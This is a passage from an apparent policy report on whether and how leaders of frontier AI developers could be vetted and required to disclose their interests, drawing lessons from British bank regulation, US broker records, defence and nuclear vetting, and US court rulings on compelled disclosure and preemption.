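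Relatives have the strongest claim to privacy because they did not choose the job. But if a rule ignored them, a leader could avoid disclosing an investment by putting it in a spouse's name. In August 2022, the EU's highest court reviewed a Lithuanian law that put the private interests of the heads of publicly funded bodies online (case C-184/20). It objected to publishing the names of spouses, partners and close relatives, partly because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

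The judges suggested that a general reference to a spouse or partner, along with the relevant interest, could be enough. An AI law could take the same approach. Ms Holt would give her brother's name to the regulator, and the public list would say only that a close relative owned a stake in the supplier. If she had only one close relative, readers could guess who it was, but they would not learn his address or anything about his other investments.

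## Do other industries vet and publish their leaders, and does it work?

British regulators vet senior bankers before they start work but publish little beyond their names and posts. In the US, anyone can look up a stockbroker's disciplinary record online. The US government investigates the managers of defence contractors in detail and publishes almost nothing it finds. Researchers have good evidence that people with bad records are more likely to offend again, but much less evidence that publishing the records prevents misconduct.

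### How a British bank gets a senior manager approved

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most British financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

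The regime applies to particular posts, such as chief executive, head of risk and chair of the board. A bank filling one of these posts first checks the candidate itself. It asks everyone who employed the candidate in the past six years for references that cover misconduct, and obtains a criminal records check where the rules require one. It then applies to the regulators and encloses a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business the candidate will be responsible for.

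The regulators then apply their fit-and-proper test, mostly by reviewing documents. They interview about 5 percent of candidates, according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Except for short-term cover, nobody can start the job until the regulators approve them.

The online Financial Services Register shows the public the person's name, firm and post, along with any disciplinary action by the regulators. The references, application and statement of responsibilities stay private.

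Refusals stay private too, because a bank that expects one can withdraw its application. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications, and banks and insurers withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone. Some of the 98 candidates may have taken another job, and outsiders can't tell them apart from the people the regulators doubted. Private withdrawals spare candidates public humiliation, but they also make it hard to check whether the regulators are too strict or too lenient.

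After approving a senior bank manager, the regulators can still punish them if the bank breaks a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and the launch locked many of them out of their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure the main supplier was ready. An AI executive who approves a model's release makes a similar decision, but usually no regulator can review afterwards whether the checks were reasonable.

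A larger group of staff below the senior managers hold jobs in which mistakes could do serious harm. Their employers, rather than the regulators, certify each year that they are fit for those jobs.

The government now wants a lighter regime. On 22 October 2026 the two regulators proposed abolishing certification and letting banks appoint some senior people without prior approval, as National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains. A bank would vet the head of internal audit or the chair of its risk committee itself, then notify the regulators. Chief executives, board chairs and heads of finance, risk and operations would still need approval. The regulators kept the requirement for heads of operations partly because of risks from AI and cyberattacks. Banks would keep their statements of responsibilities up to date but hand them over only on request.

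The FCA estimates that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that the changes would cut this by about 53 percent, according to the law firm Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could slip through. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) notes that the regulators recognise a lighter burden may bring more risk. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes also depend on a bill still before Parliament.

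### Bullying, harassment and conduct outside work

New FCA rules on "non-financial misconduct" took effect on 1 September 2026. They make clear that serious bullying, harassment or violence towards a colleague can break the regulator's conduct rules at about 37,000 non-bank firms (VinciWorks' *FCA non-financial misconduct rules are now in force* (2026)). The conduct rules for banks were already broader. The new rules do not apply to earlier behaviour, according to Birketts' *FCA final guidance on non-financial misconduct*.

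Under the accompanying guidance, harassing a colleague can be a breach in itself. Linklaters' *FCA finalises non-financial misconduct guidance* explains that conduct outside work matters only to whether someone remains fit and proper for the job. The FCA does not expect firms to monitor employees' private lives or investigate trivial allegations.

Linklaters reports that 95 percent of the 79 organisations and people who responded to the consultation wanted this guidance, probably because they would otherwise have had to guess what the regulator would count as misconduct. But in *Non-financial misconduct*, the lawyer David Hamilton notes that critics think the FCA is exceeding its remit. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, an academic analysis, lists enforcement against private misconduct, too little enforcement and a box-ticking culture among the regime's risks.

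A regulator can penalise a leader for misleading it about his associations without judging the associations themselves. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Barclays about the relationship between its then chief executive, Jes Staley, and Jeffrey Epstein, and Staley approved a reply that contained misleading statements. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him and ban him from senior posts in finance. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the fine. The tribunal could use emails and other records to test whether Staley had misled the FCA.

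Lawrence Summers left OpenAI's board over his emails with Epstein, but no official had asked him any question he was legally required to answer truthfully. A legal duty to answer a regulator truthfully would work for AI leaders without anyone having to list controversial acquaintances. But the regulator would need a proper reason to ask, or it could use its questions to harass people.

### Has the regime changed how bankers behave?

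The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) surveyed a sample of 140 banks and insurers about the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Of those that replied, 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70 percent of PRA supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

These answers are weak evidence. The firms were replying to a regulator with power over them, the PRA, which urges caution about the results for that reason. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* notes that the survey reached less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions involved. A survey by the trade body UK Finance found similar enthusiasm, but it questioned only 60 senior managers at 25 banks, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

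Employees have less reason to flatter the regulator. In an annual survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, 58 percent of bank staff agreed in 2016 that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and 66 percent agreed in 2019. This is more encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group outside the regime and the mix of staff changed, so something other than the regime may have caused the rise.

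Records of discipline give less evidence that the regime works. Over about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, although the regime covered some 7,850 senior posts. The low number could mean that senior managers behaved well or that firms avoided reporting them. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to the effect of its older pay rules.

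Enforcement was also rare. Although the FCA had opened 53 investigations, Staley was the only person to face an enforcement action under the regime in its first six years, over a whistleblower's complaint (*Rumblings over UK review of ‘bad apples’ regime*). Supporters can reply that if a rule makes people careful, it should need few punishments. The PRA describes its role as mainly supervisory and says it gets results by asking which manager is responsible for fixing a problem. That is plausible, but neither the surveys nor the enforcement figures show whether banks became safer.

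### How BrokerCheck publishes a broker's record

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision. When a brokerage firm hires a broker, it files a form called U4 in a database that FINRA shares with other regulators. The form asks about criminal charges, penalties from regulators, customer complaints, dismissals over alleged misconduct, bankruptcies and unpaid court judgments. The firm must update the form if, for example, a customer complains. When the broker leaves, the firm must file another form giving the reason.

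FINRA puts most of this information on BrokerCheck, a free public website, but some stays in the regulators' database, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. Brokerage firms must link to it from their own sites. BrokerCheck shows a broker's jobs, qualifications, disciplinary history and some financial problems, such as a recent bankruptcy, but not their home address. Former brokers' entries stay up for years because the brokers may go on to sell other financial services (Financial Planning's *Deleted*). People who manage a brokerage firm's securities business must also register, so the site covers managers as well as sales staff.

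A serious entry can end a broker's career. Someone with a felony conviction from the past ten years normally can't work as a broker unless FINRA makes an exception, and deliberately hiding a required fact can also disqualify a person. A lesser entry, such as a customer complaint, carries no automatic penalty. FINRA publishes it and lets employers and customers decide what to do.

BrokerCheck publishes some unproven allegations. Brokers can comment on an entry or ask an arbitrator to recommend erasing a complaint, for example because it was false or they were not involved. The InvestmentNews opinion article *The broker's case for a chance at a clean record* argues that this process is flawed and harms brokers.

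### What a broker's record predicts

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the records of all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. About 12 percent had an incident on their record, and 7 percent had one that counted as misconduct. At some of the largest firms, over 15 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct.

The fivefold risk of new misconduct that Griffin and colleagues mention comes from this study. But only about a third of the advisers with misconduct records offended again during the study.

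The same data suggest that publication alone isn't enough to stop misconduct. Advisers' records were already public, yet misconduct was common. Firms dismissed about half of the offenders, but 44 percent of those dismissed found a job at another firm within a year, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. The article also suggests that ordinary investors don't know the records exist. Egan and colleagues found that firms with persistent misconduct survived alongside firms with clean records.

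Egan and colleagues recommended publicising the records better, according to Investment Executive. We can't tell from their data whether that would work, because every adviser's record was public and there were no similar advisers with secret records for comparison. Misconduct might have been even more common without BrokerCheck.

### Does publishing a record prevent misconduct?

The best evidence comes from brokers who tried to have complaints erased. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) examines 6,660 requests made between 2007 and 2016, which covered about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers who had a complaint erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct.

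That figure shows only that the erased complaints contained useful information. Honigsberg and Jacob used the random assignment of arbitrators to test whether erasing a complaint changes what happens next. Some arbitrators are more lenient than others, so two brokers with equally strong cases could get different decisions by luck. Comparing brokers who drew lenient arbitrators with those who drew strict ones separates the effect of erasure from differences between the brokers. Brokers whose complaints were erased were more likely to reoffend than those whose requests were denied, and their long-term career prospects improved.

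An earlier draft of *Deleting misconduct* contained a result that seems to contradict this. Brokers whose requests to delete complaints had failed were an even greater risk than those whose requests had succeeded. But arbitrators presumably refused the worst cases, so the two groups differed from the start. The comparison based on random assignment of arbitrators covers borderline cases, which another arbitrator might well have decided differently. In those cases, keeping the complaint on file seems to have prevented some misconduct.

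This is evidence for keeping records, but it doesn't prove that the public has to see them. Erasing a complaint removes it from the regulators' database as well as from BrokerCheck, so future employers, regulators and customers all lose the warning. If the records protect customers mainly because employers refuse to hire risky brokers, a confidential file that employers could consult might work about as well. British banks already exchange misconduct references in private. Reporters' discoveries about US judges' shareholdings are better evidence for publication.

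Most complaints against brokers are not proven, yet the study found that the erased ones predicted misconduct. A rule that published only proven findings would therefore protect innocent leaders but discard some useful warnings. This strengthens the case for filing unproven claims confidentially with a regulator. FINRA tightened its process for erasing complaints in 2023, and brokers who make a separate request now need the unanimous agreement of three specially trained arbitrators.

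California's experience with pay shows that publication can change behaviour without improving it. Mas found that city managers' pay fell further where it had been high, but no further where it had been out of line with measurable features of the city. Readers of AI leaders' disclosures might likewise react to the size of a fortune and overlook a smaller holding that creates a conflict of interest. A disclosure form that explains how each holding relates to the developer's business would reduce this risk.

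### Defence contractors and nuclear plants

A company needs a security clearance before it can take on most classified work for the US government. It files a form about foreign interests with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which supervises most contractors. The company must report foreign holders of 5 percent or more of its voting shares, directors who are not US citizens, and large debts or revenue from abroad. It must also say whether its directors or executives hold positions with foreign organisations.

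The agency then vets the people in charge. The most senior manager and the officials responsible for security must hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's. They fill in a long questionnaire about their jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record, and investigators check the answers. Other directors can usually avoid this if the board formally bars them from seeing classified information. If a manager who needs a clearance can't get one, the company must replace them or risk losing its own clearance.

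Foreign ownership does not always disqualify a company from classified US government work. Under a proxy agreement, for example, the foreign owner keeps the profits but hands most of its voting rights to US citizens approved by the government. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust similarly separates the power to choose directors from a financial stake in the company, but its trustees don't need government approval.

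Almost all security clearance files are secret. But when a contractor's employee challenges the denial of a clearance, a judge at the Defense Department can hear the case, and the department publishes the decisions with the names removed. Anyone can read how the judges weighed a foreign investment or an unpaid debt without learning whose it was. British regulators could likewise reveal more about the candidates they doubt by removing the names. This would be harder with AI leaders, who are so few that readers could often guess the name.

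The rules for nuclear plants are a little more open. An applicant for a reactor licence must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the names, addresses and citizenship of its directors and principal officers, and say whether foreigners own or control it. The commission generally publishes applications but can withhold personal details. It must also approve any later transfer of control. Federal law has long barred foreign-controlled companies from holding these licences, although Congress relaxed the ban for some friendly countries in 2024.

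People who can walk around a nuclear plant without an escort undergo the most intrusive criminal, credit and psychological checks. These remain confidential, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its orders banning people from nuclear work for misconduct. Executives who never enter the protected areas may avoid the personal checks, even if they set the safety budget. A similar rule based on access at an AI developer would cover the engineers who handle a model but could miss the chief executive who decides when to release it.

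Secrecy makes it hard to tell how well this vetting works. Researchers could follow brokers for years because their records were public, but they have no similar list of the managers the government cleared or refused. The checks also focus on spying and blackmail, so a chief executive who was loyal to the US and free of debt could pass them while owning a large stake in a domestic supplier.

### Which parts would work for AI developers?

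| | British senior bankers | US brokers | Cleared defence contractors | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 7,850 senior posts under the PRA in 2020 | About 1.2 million people between 2005 and 2015 | Thousands of companies | Probably a couple of hundred people |
| Permission needed | A banking licence | Registration | A clearance, for classified work only | No general licence in the US |
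| Who can keep an unsuitable leader out | The PRA or the FCA | FINRA or another regulator | The US government | The board or shareholders |

The biggest difference is that a British bank needs a licence from the PRA to operate, so it obeys when the PRA objects to its chief executive. A regulator without that power could collect and publish information about an AI leader, but could not keep the person out of the job. Defence clearances show that a government can exert some of this control as a customer, by refusing contracts to companies whose managers fail the checks. This gives it no power over a developer that can do without those contracts.

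A regulator could look closely at 200 AI leaders for far less than the British regime costs, because much of that cost comes from assessing and certifying large numbers of staff every year. But if AI leaders had misconduct records at the same rate as financial advisers, only about 14 of the 200 would have one, far too few to work out which facts predict a dangerous decision.

A clean BrokerCheck entry suggests that no customer or regulator has reported a problem with a broker in years of supervised work. Most AI leaders have probably never worked in a system that records complaints against them, so a clean record might only mean that nobody was tracking their conduct. A new regime would therefore have to begin by disclosing leaders' current interests and responsibilities, and build up records of conduct over time.

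Judging competence would also be harder. Bank regulators can draw on decades of bank failures when they interview a head of risk, but people disagree about what makes someone good at running an AI developer. Some people told the PRA that banks might avoid risk by putting forward candidates who resembled previous ones. An AI regulator could similarly lead developers to favour former bankers and officials, and shut out researchers with unusual careers who understand the technology better.

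Vetting executives also leaves founders' voting power in place. If a regulator forced Elon Musk out as SpaceX's chief executive, he could still use his votes to choose most of the directors who appointed his successor. British banking law requires owners to be vetted too. Anyone who wants 10 percent or more of a bank's shares or votes needs approval from the PRA, which considers the person's reputation. At Anthropic, a similar rule would cover Founder LLC, the founders' voting company.

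The statement of responsibilities is the easiest feature to copy because it needs no licence, long record or theory about which private conduct matters. A developer could use one to state in advance who can stop a model, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, and who is responsible for the safety tests. The parliamentary commission argued for this approach because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Britain keeps these statements private, but a developer could publish its own without the names.

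## Would disclosure rules for AI leaders survive in US courts?

A US legislature could make developers publish something like Britain's statements of responsibilities, but a developer could ask a court to block the law. It might argue that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak, that the agency that issued the rule had no power to do so, or that another state's law or a federal law takes priority. No US court seems to have ruled on a disclosure law aimed at AI developers' leaders, so predictions rest on cases about other subjects, including lawyers' advertisements, minerals from Congo and greenhouse gases.

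### Three tests for compelled speech

In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. It has since applied the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech to companies. But governments also make companies list ingredients and warn of risks, so courts use a stricter or more lenient test depending on what the company is required to say.

| Test | Speech it usually covers | What the government must show |
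|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech in general | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, roughly speech about a business transaction | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going much further than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures within commercial speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |

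Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, so the outcome depends heavily on whether a judge treats the disclosure as commercial speech. In its *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025), a brief against California's climate disclosure laws, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that strict scrutiny is the starting point and that the state has to justify its law. According to the brief, California accepted that starting point and relied on the argument that its laws compelled only commercial speech.

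The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not adding that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court sided with Ohio on that point. It reasoned that a business has little constitutional interest in leaving out a plain fact about its own terms.

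A disclosure can fail this test if experts disagree about whether it is true. California required a cancer warning on food containing acrylamide, a chemical that can form during frying and baking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found the warning controversial and misleading because scientists disagreed about whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in humans (Broggi, 2022, *This Blog Post May Cause Cancer In California*). An AI developer could raise the same objection to a law requiring it to state that its chief executive's shareholding endangers the public.

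*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the test further. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply the *Zauderer* test, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is controversial. But the majority said it was not questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Disclosing a director's stake in a supplier is closer to disclosing the costs Zauderer left out than to posting the clinics' notice, because it concerns the developer's own business.

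### Facts, labels and reasons

Congress wanted to discourage trade in minerals that funded war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under a 2012 SEC rule, companies that used tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold had to investigate where the metal came from. Some then had to say, in a report and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down that statement in 2014 and again, after a rehearing, in 2015. The majority objected to making companies call their own products "ethically tainted". It also limited the *Zauderer* test largely to advertising and product labels, a narrower reading than some other courts use. Companies still had to investigate and report. A law that requires an AI company to list a director's stakes is therefore more likely to survive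 a court challenge than one that requires it to describe the director as "conflicted".

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction between a company's policies and its opinions. California had made large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and other contentious material. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) counted at least 161 separate disclosures in the original law.

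The judges ordered a halt to these reports while the case continued. They reasoned that a platform's terms may be commercial speech, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, 2024). At the hearing, one judge had asked whether California could make the San Francisco Chronicle's opinion page explain its plans for ideological balance (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *9th Circuit*).

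The Constitution sometimes allows a law to require companies to give reasons for their decisions. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered an SEC rule that made companies explain why they bought back their own shares. It found that the rule passed the *Zauderer* test but rejected it on other grounds, including weak analysis of costs and benefits. Explaining a share purchase does not require a company to take a position on a subject like hate speech. By the same reasoning, a law could probably require a board to explain why it approved a deal with one of its directors, but requiring it to explain why it considers its chief executive trustworthy would be much riskier legally.

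### Training data and greenhouse gases

The most relevant AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, but Anthropic and OpenAI are complying with it, as Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* notes.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his finding that the summaries help people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's, which makes them commercial speech. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' opinions by targeting their data, but Bernal found nothing in the law's wording to support this.

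xAI also claimed that publishing the summaries would reveal trade secrets and amount to taking its property without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that Bernal found the company's evidence too general, but left it free to make a better case later. He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was valid. A developer would struggle to present its chief executive's shareholding as a trade secret, though the price in a supplier's contract might be one.

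The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

The drug-price ruling, *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), let Oregon require manufacturers to report pricing information to a state regulator. The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came on 9 November 2026 and divided California's disclosure laws into parts that a law on AI leaders could resemble. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes the result:

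| What companies had to report | How the judges classified it | Outcome for now |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and purchased energy | Commercial speech, because it is factual and relevant to investors | Companies must report |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties | Not commercial speech | Probably unconstitutional |
| Financial risks from climate change | Not commercial speech, because it requires predictions and judgements | Probably unconstitutional |

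Disclosing a developer's ownership and its deals with insiders is like disclosing a company's own emissions, because the developer has the records and the facts matter to investors. Disclosing what directors' relatives own seems more like disclosing suppliers' emissions, because the developer would have to collect the information from people it does not control. The judges also objected to what Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) calls "subjective, value-laden judgments" about the climate. A statement about a chief executive's character would be at least as subjective.

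*Sanchez* is more of a problem for anyone who wants disclosure for the public's sake. The judges treated emissions as commercial speech because investors could use the figures, and Bernal took the same view of training-data summaries because customers could use them. Someone who fears an unsafe model but neither invests in the developer nor buys from it has no transaction with it. A legislature would therefore have a better chance in court if it stressed the interests of investors and customers, even if it was mainly concerned about everyone else. Ann Lipton complains about the same distortion in securities law.

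Even that approach might fail on appeal, because the Supreme Court could agree with Judge Mark Bennett's dissent in *Sanchez*. He thought that a fact does not become commercial merely because investors might find it useful. Legal Newsline's *California's 'ventriloquist' act has business world on its knee* quotes the Chamber's warning that states could otherwise demand "executives' political affiliations". That warning is fair if usefulness to some audience is enough to make a fact commercial, but it is much weaker if a law covers only financial facts about the company's own dealings.

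A law should also include a clause that keeps the rest of it in force if a court strikes down one part. California's emissions law has such a clause, but a lower court must still decide whether the valid parts can work without the invalid ones. If it decides they can't, it could strike down the valid parts too.

### Confidential filings and leaders' own finances

Regulator-only filing lowers the constitutional risk but does not remove it. California used to require charities to give its attorney general the names of their largest donors in confidence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck this down 6–3 because the requirement burdened freedom of association and the state rarely used the lists to start investigations. California had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential documents online. A regulator that collected AI leaders' memberships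 and donations without a clear use for them could lose for the same reasons.

The Supreme Court is more willing to uphold disclosure rules when they concern elections. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring disclosure of who pays for election advertising. A rule requiring AI leaders to disclose gifts to groups that campaign for candidates is therefore more likely to survive than one covering every charity or church they support.

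State constitutions can also limit what leaders must disclose about their finances. In 1970, California's Supreme Court struck down a law that made public officials list almost every investment above $10,000, including those unrelated to their jobs. Four years later it upheld a law that covered only interests an official's decisions could affect. A list that was too broad for officials would probably be too broad for AI executives. The narrower kind of law would cover Ms Holt's stake in a chip supplier but not her holiday home.

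### Nasdaq's diversity rule and California's board quotas

Disputes about who sits on boards have mostly depended on other areas of law. In 2021 the SEC approved a rule proposed by Nasdaq for companies listed on its exchange. Companies had to publish how many of their directors were in each category of sex and race and how many were LGBTQ+, though directors could decline to answer. Most companies also had to have at least two directors the rule counted as diverse, including a woman, or explain why they did not.

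The full Fifth Circuit struck the rule down on 11 December 2024, by nine votes to eight, in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC*. The majority did not decide the challengers' free speech claim. It held that the SEC could approve an exchange's rule only if the rule served the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act, such as preventing fraud and market manipulation, and that directors' demographics had too little to do with those purposes. The dissenting judges thought the SEC could approve a private exchange's rule that many investors wanted. Nasdaq did not appeal.

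An SEC rule on AI leaders would raise the same question about the agency's powers. Conflicts of interest are close to fraud and self-dealing, so a rule on directors' stakes in suppliers would have a good chance of surviving. A rule on directors' knowledge of AI safety would be less likely to survive, unless the SEC could show that investors need the information to value the company. SpaceX could bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit because its headquarters are in Texas.

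Congress could remove this objection by ordering the SEC to make the rule. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, it told the SEC to make listed companies disclose whether their audit committee included a financial expert and, if not, why not. A similar law could require disclosures about AI safety experts. It would need to define an expert by factual criteria, such as years spent testing models, so that companies would not have to give an opinion about who qualifies.

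California went further than Nasdaq and set quotas. A 2018 law required listed companies headquartered there to have women on their boards, and a 2020 law did the same for racial minorities and LGBT people. Fines started at $100,000. In 2022 state judges struck down both laws for violating the California constitution's guarantee of equal treatment, and in 2023 a federal judge ruled against the 2020 law too.

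Those rulings make any quota by race or sex very risky, but they did not settle whether a state may ask companies just to report the numbers. Letting directors decline to answer and publishing totals instead of names would help a state defend such a rule, but on a board as small as Anthropic's, readers could often identify individual directors from the totals. Rules on expertise and independence avoid the equal-treatment problem because they do not classify people by race or sex.

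### The state of incorporation

A company's internal affairs include how shareholders elect and remove directors and what directors owe the company. Under a long-standing principle, only the state where the company incorporated governs these matters, because a company could not obey conflicting state rules on who had won a board election. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations based in California, and SpaceX is a Texas corporation.

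Delaware's Supreme Court applied this principle in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005). A Delaware company did so much business in California that a California law gave one class of its shareholders a separate vote on a merger. The court refused to apply the California law, so those shareholders could not block the deal. California could face a similar obstacle if it gave its officials the power to remove Anthropic's directors. California does have an agreement covering the board of OpenAI's Delaware company, but OpenAI consented to it.

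A disclosure rule does not change anyone's vote, so it is much less likely to violate the principle. California already requires listed companies that do business there to file an annual statement, even if they incorporated elsewhere. The statement covers directors' pay, company loans to directors, and whether any director or executive officer has been convicted of fraud in the past ten years.

The compulsory AI Safety Committee that Fan and Nguyen propose is a harder case because it would change how a board works. Delaware could impose one on its own corporations, but they could then reincorporate in another state. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

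### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, Congress has considered several laws that would generally preempt state AI rules but has passed none. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of these laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither the president nor the agency can override state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a lawsuit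 may still lead a state to change one. Colorado replaced its main AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the preempted laws would include AB 2013, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at the same event that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most. That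 objection is weaker against a rule that covers only a few very large developers.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety provisions separately in July. Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and openness about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

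The bill does not mention owners, directors or officers in that section, so its effect on rules about leaders would depend on the details:

- A state could probably still require developers to disclose shareholdings and insider deals, which are not policies for managing catastrophic risk.
- A duty to say who approves a model's release could fall within the ban, because it describes how the developer manages such risks.
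- A state fit-and-proper test would probably fail if a developer needed the approval before it could train or release a model. The same clause mentions "registration", which might affect New York's registration of developers.
- A disclosure law that covered all large companies would survive, because the bill spares general laws that do not target AI developers.

On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she has not released the full text. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

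Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

### Possible duties ranked by legal risk

The ranking below is a prediction and runs from the safest duty to the riskiest. It assumes that the legislature requires publication and limits the law to frontier developers.

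| Duty to disclose | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and controls the developer, and its deals with insiders | Lowest | These are facts about the company's own business, and listed companies already publish them |
| Court judgments and regulators' findings about leaders' honesty | Low | An official record exists, and existing rules already cover many of them |
| Who can approve or stop a model's release | Low for Congress, higher for a state | The fact is simple, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced might override a state's rule |
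| Leaders' stakes in suppliers, customers and rivals | Moderate | The stakes bear on the business, but they are the leaders' own property, and relatives' stakes are further removed |
| Large gifts to groups that campaign on AI law | Moderate | Courts accept disclosure about elections but protect other associations more strongly |
| Directors' race, sex or sexual orientation | High | The link to investors is contested, and pressure to change the numbers could break equal-treatment law |
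| Every investment a leader's household owns | High | Most of the list would have nothing to do with the job |
| Unproven complaints and private settlements | High | The company would have to repeat accusations that it may believe are false |
| Explanations of a leader's values, associations or private conduct | Highest | The company would have to give opinions on contested subjects, which invites strict scrutiny |

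Letting companies file settlements and complaints confidentially would considerably reduce the legal risk if the regulator had a specific use for the information. Confidentiality would be unlikely to save rules on leaders' values, because the company would still have to write an opinion for the state.

A state can also use ordinary consumer-protection law against false claims that a company chooses to make about its leaders' values. If a developer advertised its trustees as financially disinterested while one of them owned shares in a rival, the state could sue over the false statement without having compelled the company to say anything.

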